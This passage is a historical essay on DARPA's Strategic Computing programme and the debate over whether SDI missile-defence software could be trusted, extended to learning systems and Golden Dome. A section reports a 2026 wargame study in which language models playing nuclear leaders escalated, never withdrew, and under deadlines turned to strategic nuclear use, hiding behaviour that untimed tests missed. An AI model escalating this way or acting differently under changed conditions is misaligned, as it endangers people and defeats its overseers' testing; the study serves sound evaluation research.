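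In December 1984 a Pentagon advisory panel endorsed the applications in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) and added others, such as logistics. Two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped to develop SAGE and was president of MITRE, the company Ornstein had chosen not to join, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of the software for IBM's System/360 computers, feared the programme would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. They objected that the machines would not work, while Ornstein's group was more afraid of machines that appeared to work and then failed in a crisis.

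### What the programme delivered

SCI ended on 30 June 1993, after DARPA had spent almost exactly $1 billion on it. By then the agency had turned to building very fast computers for scientific calculation.

The land vehicle did worst. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the aerospace company Martin Marietta built it under a $10.6 million contract. In May 1985 it followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds. By 1986 it could drive at 20 kilometres an hour on a test track with some obstacles, and in the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it had selected itself, steering around gullies and bushes. But changes in light, shadow or the state of the road could make it behave quite differently from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but not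 in a car park. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

The Air Force was much keener on the pilot's associate. It gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to develop versions, and each company matched its funding. Lockheed's version combined five expert systems for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In a simulator in March 1988, it detected a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasion, but it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight.

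Better computers could fix the speed problem. It was harder to deal with the conflicting advice that the expert systems, each with its own objective, sometimes gave the pilot. The software also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the aircraft's position after them. The project faltered around 1991 and never reached a standard cockpit. Two of the Air Force officers who ran it, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that engineers still lacked techniques for checking whether such systems were correct.

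Battle management was the project that succeeded. At Pearl Harbor, the developers installed a test system near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, fed it the same data the headquarters received and kept it isolated from real operations. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987 it could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours. SCI money also helped produce DART, a logistics program that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything SCI had spent on AI.

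These results support the three authors' scepticism about AI's promises. The vehicle's trouble with shadows is the kind of brittleness they described, and DARPA never got its general-purpose expert system. But it is hard to credit them with foresight about the details, because speech recognition and language understanding, both on their list of DARPA's ambitions, met or exceeded their targets. Their main warning remained untested because SCI produced no autonomous weapon that could have made a devastating decision. The Navy's system is not evidence against that warning, since officers made the decisions and had time to check the system's work.

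### Systems that learn from data

A successor to the land vehicle bears on whether the argument still holds. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built their own robot vehicle, NavLab, with SCI money. In 1988 a graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, published a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, without anyone having to write rules describing a road. In 1995 a later vehicle, using a system that combined this approach with a more conventional one, drove itself for 98 per cent of a trip from Washington to San Diego. It failed at night on new asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

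Much of the 1984 argument about common sense does not apply to systems that learn from data. A language model acquires a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, including what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, without anyone having to list it. Fully automatic translation, which the three cited as an unfulfilled promise of AI, is now routine, and their comparison with a small child is out of date.

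Their more general premise, that any system responds well only to a limited range of situations, has held up better. The limit now depends on what the training data covered and how far a model can generalise from it. This is harder to inspect than a list of rules. DARPA had liked expert systems partly because they could show which rules had led to a conclusion. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

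Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how such models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

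No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) attracted the most attention, but it counts threats. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to the 1984 argument. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. This is close to what Ornstein and his colleagues feared, though the surprise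 came from a change in the game's conditions rather than an event that nobody had imagined.

The experiment's games had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting, and newer models may behave differently. No people played, so the experiment cannot show that the models did worse than human leaders would have. Payne cites a fairer comparison from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was described.

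"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he adds that models already advise human strategists and will do so more. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise says AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation. A promise to keep humans in charge of a launch leaves open how far they may rely on advice from AI.

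The 1984 article was about machines that make decisions, and it applies to machines that give advice only where people have no real chance to question that advice. The Navy's planners at Pearl Harbor could check a 90-minute calculation against work they had once done by hand over 15 hours. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would have no time for such a check, and would be asking for advice under a deadline, which sharply changed how the models played in Payne's games.

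## Whether missile-defence software could be trusted

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) posed a harder software problem than any of DARPA's three applications. In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The weapons his officials considered included rockets and lasers in orbit. Computers would have to direct them through a battle of perhaps half an hour that nobody could rehearse. CPSR and its allies argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust such software, while supporters thought a simpler design would make the software manageable.

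### From launch to interception

The Pentagon's SDI office appointed the Eastport Study Group to examine this "battle management" software. The panel's report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), divides the flight of a land-based missile into three phases and assumes at least one layer of defence for each.

| Phase | Length | What the defence faces |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | A large, fragile missile with a very hot exhaust |
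| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | About 10 warheads from each missile, mixed with decoys |
| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | Warheads entering the atmosphere, which separates them from lighter decoys |

The software would have to detect each launch and work out where the missile came from and where it was going. It would then assign a weapon to the target, aim and fire it, check whether the shot had worked, and pass any surviving targets to the next layer of defences. A hit in the boost phase would be the most valuable because it would remove all of a missile's warheads and decoys at once. After that phase, the software would have to track many more objects, and in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

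Few of the orbiting weapons could fire in the boost phase. The panel assumed a range of about 2,000 kilometres, so each weapon platform would cover only 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one place, 2.5 per cent of the platforms would be within range, compared with about 10 per cent if the missiles rose from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres.

People would have little time to take part in the battle. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, says the defence would have four or five minutes in the boost phase, but insists that a military commander should authorise the battle. The Eastport panel thought a purely defensive force might not need the same degree of human control as nuclear missiles. In either case, software would choose the individual targets once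 the battle began.

### The size of the program

An Air Force research centre in Rome, New York, estimated that the software would need 24.61 million lines of code. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August 1985, reported this figure in Neumann's forum and said the panel spoke of the Air Force work with contempt. The Heritage Foundation said other estimates went as high as 100 million lines, and put the software for the American long-distance telephone system at 50 million lines.

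Here is an illustration with assumed fault rates. If one fault remained in every 10,000 lines after testing, which is 0.1 per thousand, a program of 24.61 million lines would contain about 2,461 faults. Most would probably be harmless. Suppose that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to disable the defence, independently of the others. The expected number of disabling faults, *m*, is then about 2.46, and the chance that there is at least one is

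1 − e^(−*m*),

or about 91 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's own technology advisers, gives as an example of a standard for trustworthy software a chance below 1 in 1,000 that an unacceptable flaw remains. On the same assumptions, the program could contain no more than about one fault of any kind.

The result depends heavily on the assumed proportion of 1 in 1,000, and nobody knew the real figure. A smaller program would have fewer faults, but it would still be hard to show that none of them was disabling.

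### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter on why the software would be untrustworthy, and published them in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) for other scientists to judge. He had researched software for more than 20 years, including more than eight on programs for military aircraft, and stressed that he had never objected to defence work as such.

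This made him a useful ally for CPSR, which circulated his essays. But Finn and DuPont (2020) point out in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* that he did not share all of CPSR's objections to using computers in nuclear weapons research. He did share its dislike of military funding for computer science, at least on grounds of efficiency. In his last essay, he answers people who argued that SDI was worth funding even if it failed, because it would produce good research.

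Parnas began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. If a bridge carries a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry safely, an engineer can be fairly confident about a 15-tonne one, because small changes in load cause small changes in the structure. A program, however, can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them, so each test gives much less information about the untested cases. There are also far too many cases to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation by computer scientist John Shore that checking every addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

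Programmers still manage to write useful software, mostly by trial and error. Parnas argued that a missile defence would remove the conditions that make this possible. The program would rely on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change both on the day of the battle. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. It would also have to work the first time, whereas the armed forces were used to repairing software in the field. Parnas knew of programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and of trucks used in Vietnam with debugging notes on the walls.

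CPSR gave similar reasons in its 1987 training material for speakers, which Finn and DuPont quote. It warned that the code would be too complex to trust, that nobody could test the system, and that an unexpected form of attack might defeat it. CPSR also called SDI "an armed early warning system", meaning that a false alert like those of 1979 and 1980 might set it off.

Parnas did not believe that better methods would make missile-defence software trustworthy. Since 1977 he had worked on a Navy project to rewrite an existing real-time program using the best academic techniques. The Navy had expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors but did not eliminate them. They also worked best when engineers had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI.

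He had even less faith in expert systems, and he doubted that any human specialist could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either, because the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and SDI had no trustworthy specification to prove its software against. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

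John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected in August 1985 that no accepted principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging such a program. He suspected that critics were using the authority of their profession to support a political cause. Parnas replied that he had made only the weaker claim that nobody could know the program had been debugged. McCarthy was right that this did not prove SDI impossible. But a country needs grounds for confidence in a defence before deciding to rely on it, and Parnas's weaker claim was enough to show that those grounds were missing.

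### Loose coordination

In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls a 1985 debate at MIT where four prominent computer scientists argued the two sides' positions on SDI computing, and which the national press covered. By then the panel had been working on its own answer to Parnas for months.

According to Horning, the Eastport Study Group's members accepted that nobody could use existing techniques to produce the software described in an earlier government study, the Fletcher Report. They also accepted that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof together would not solve the problem. Companies designing the defence had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated software as an addition that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total. The group proposed instead that the need for simple, testable software should shape the whole system.

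The Fletcher Report had described a shared file of every object in flight as an ideal. The file would help weapons avoid shooting at the same target, but all of them would depend on it. The panel calculated that such tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases. It preferred small battle groups of satellites that could act on their own, using information from other groups when they had it. The panel would keep close coordination for central command and for combining data from nearby sensors.

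Smaller parts would also be easier to test. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can estimate the hit rate of a large force, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel hoped to judge a defence the same way, by testing a few groups and adding up the results. It also proposed feeding simulated attacks through the satellites after launch. Its members told Horning that the software could run in orbit for five or ten years before any weapons were added, though somebody pointed out that this would leave the most important functions untested.

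Ornstein reportedly replied in a 1986 CPSR paper, "Loose Coupling: Does It Make the SDI Software Trustworthy?". Parnas's essays suggest one answer. He had seen software survive failures only where engineers could predict the likely faults from experience, the faults were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought a missile defence met none of these conditions, though Ornstein's Pluribus roughly met them, since a network can wait a minute for a restart.

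Independence is the most important of these conditions for the panel's plan. If 100 battle groups each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, 10 will fail on average and the chance of 90 or more failing is practically zero. If all 100 run the same program, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains a flaw which the attack will expose, the average is still 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them will fail. Tests on a few groups would not reveal the difference unless they happened to reproduce the attack.

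Loose coordination therefore protects against a broken satellite or a lost radio link much better than against a mistaken assumption about Soviet decoys. Designers could write different programs for different groups, but teams who had never seen the decoys might all make the same wrong guess. The panel's design was still an improvement, because it removed many of the interactions in which software errors arise.

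### The assessment for Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined catastrophic failure, somewhat arbitrarily, as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance. Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had put together the Eastport report, were on the office's advisory panel, but the conclusions were the office's own.

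The office based this on experience with other large systems. The telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. The United States had written software for terminal missile defence, but adding the boost and midcourse phases would make the task much harder. Engineers had designed the earlier Safeguard system carefully, but only when they tested it by firing one or two missiles at a time towards it did they discover that they had designed it to survive the wrong set of faults. They corrected this in a few weeks, changing perhaps 10 per cent of the operational code, because they had planned for such changes.

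The SDI office replied that it could manage the software and test it adequately. It noted that the military had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. The comparison with Minuteman is weak because, as the Eastport panel had pointed out, missiles can be tested one at a time. Aegis is a closer comparison because it coordinates sensors and weapons against an enemy who may do something new, but it defended a much smaller area and had no weapons in space.

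The Heritage Foundation complained that critics had assumed a single central computer. By 1989 the SDI office was studying Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer and able to work almost alone. The foundation also argued that simulated attacks would be realistic because a computer cannot tell a simulation from a real attack. Computers cannot tell the difference, but that does not answer Thompson's objection about what the people who write a simulation leave out.

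Much of the disagreement came from different goals. The SDI office told the assessors that it had never aimed for a leakproof shield. Its first phase was meant to make Soviet planners less certain of success, and even a defence of doubtful reliability might do that. Reagan, however, had spoken of making the missiles obsolete. For that, Americans would have to trust the software enough to stop depending on the threat of retaliation, and Parnas's argument is strongest against this goal.

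### The end of SDI

In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, declared SDI over, renamed its office and shifted the main effort to defence against shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union's collapse had removed the main reason for a defence against thousands of warheads. Finn and DuPont, citing a book published in 1992, put SDI's cost at $22 billion over eight years.

Nobody had built the full system, so its software had never been tested in use. The end of the programme does not show that the critics were right about the software, since a programme can end because it is expensive or because its enemy has disappeared. The panel's rejection of the Fletcher Report's design in 1985 is better evidence for them, because supporters of SDI examined the software that design would need and agreed that nobody could write it with the methods of the time.

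### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States, later named Golden Dome. It was to defend against attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, using interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working before the end of his term. The boost phase still lasts only minutes, so software would again have to do most of the tracking and aiming, even if a person gave the command to start.

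Engineers have better tools than they had in 1985. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, many times the length of the programs Parnas had seen proved. Language models now write working programs from plain English descriptions. Companies operate thousands of satellites and update their software in orbit, which gives engineers some of the practical experience that SDI lacked.

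Missile defences have also been used in combat. In April 2024, American destroyers used the Aegis system to shoot down Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel. Engineers can study such an engagement and correct the software before the next one, which is how Parnas said software becomes reliable. It is less clear how much this experience would help against a large nuclear attack, with many more warheads and with decoys the defenders had never seen. Even if a language model wrote the code faster, someone would still have to specify what those decoys would look like.
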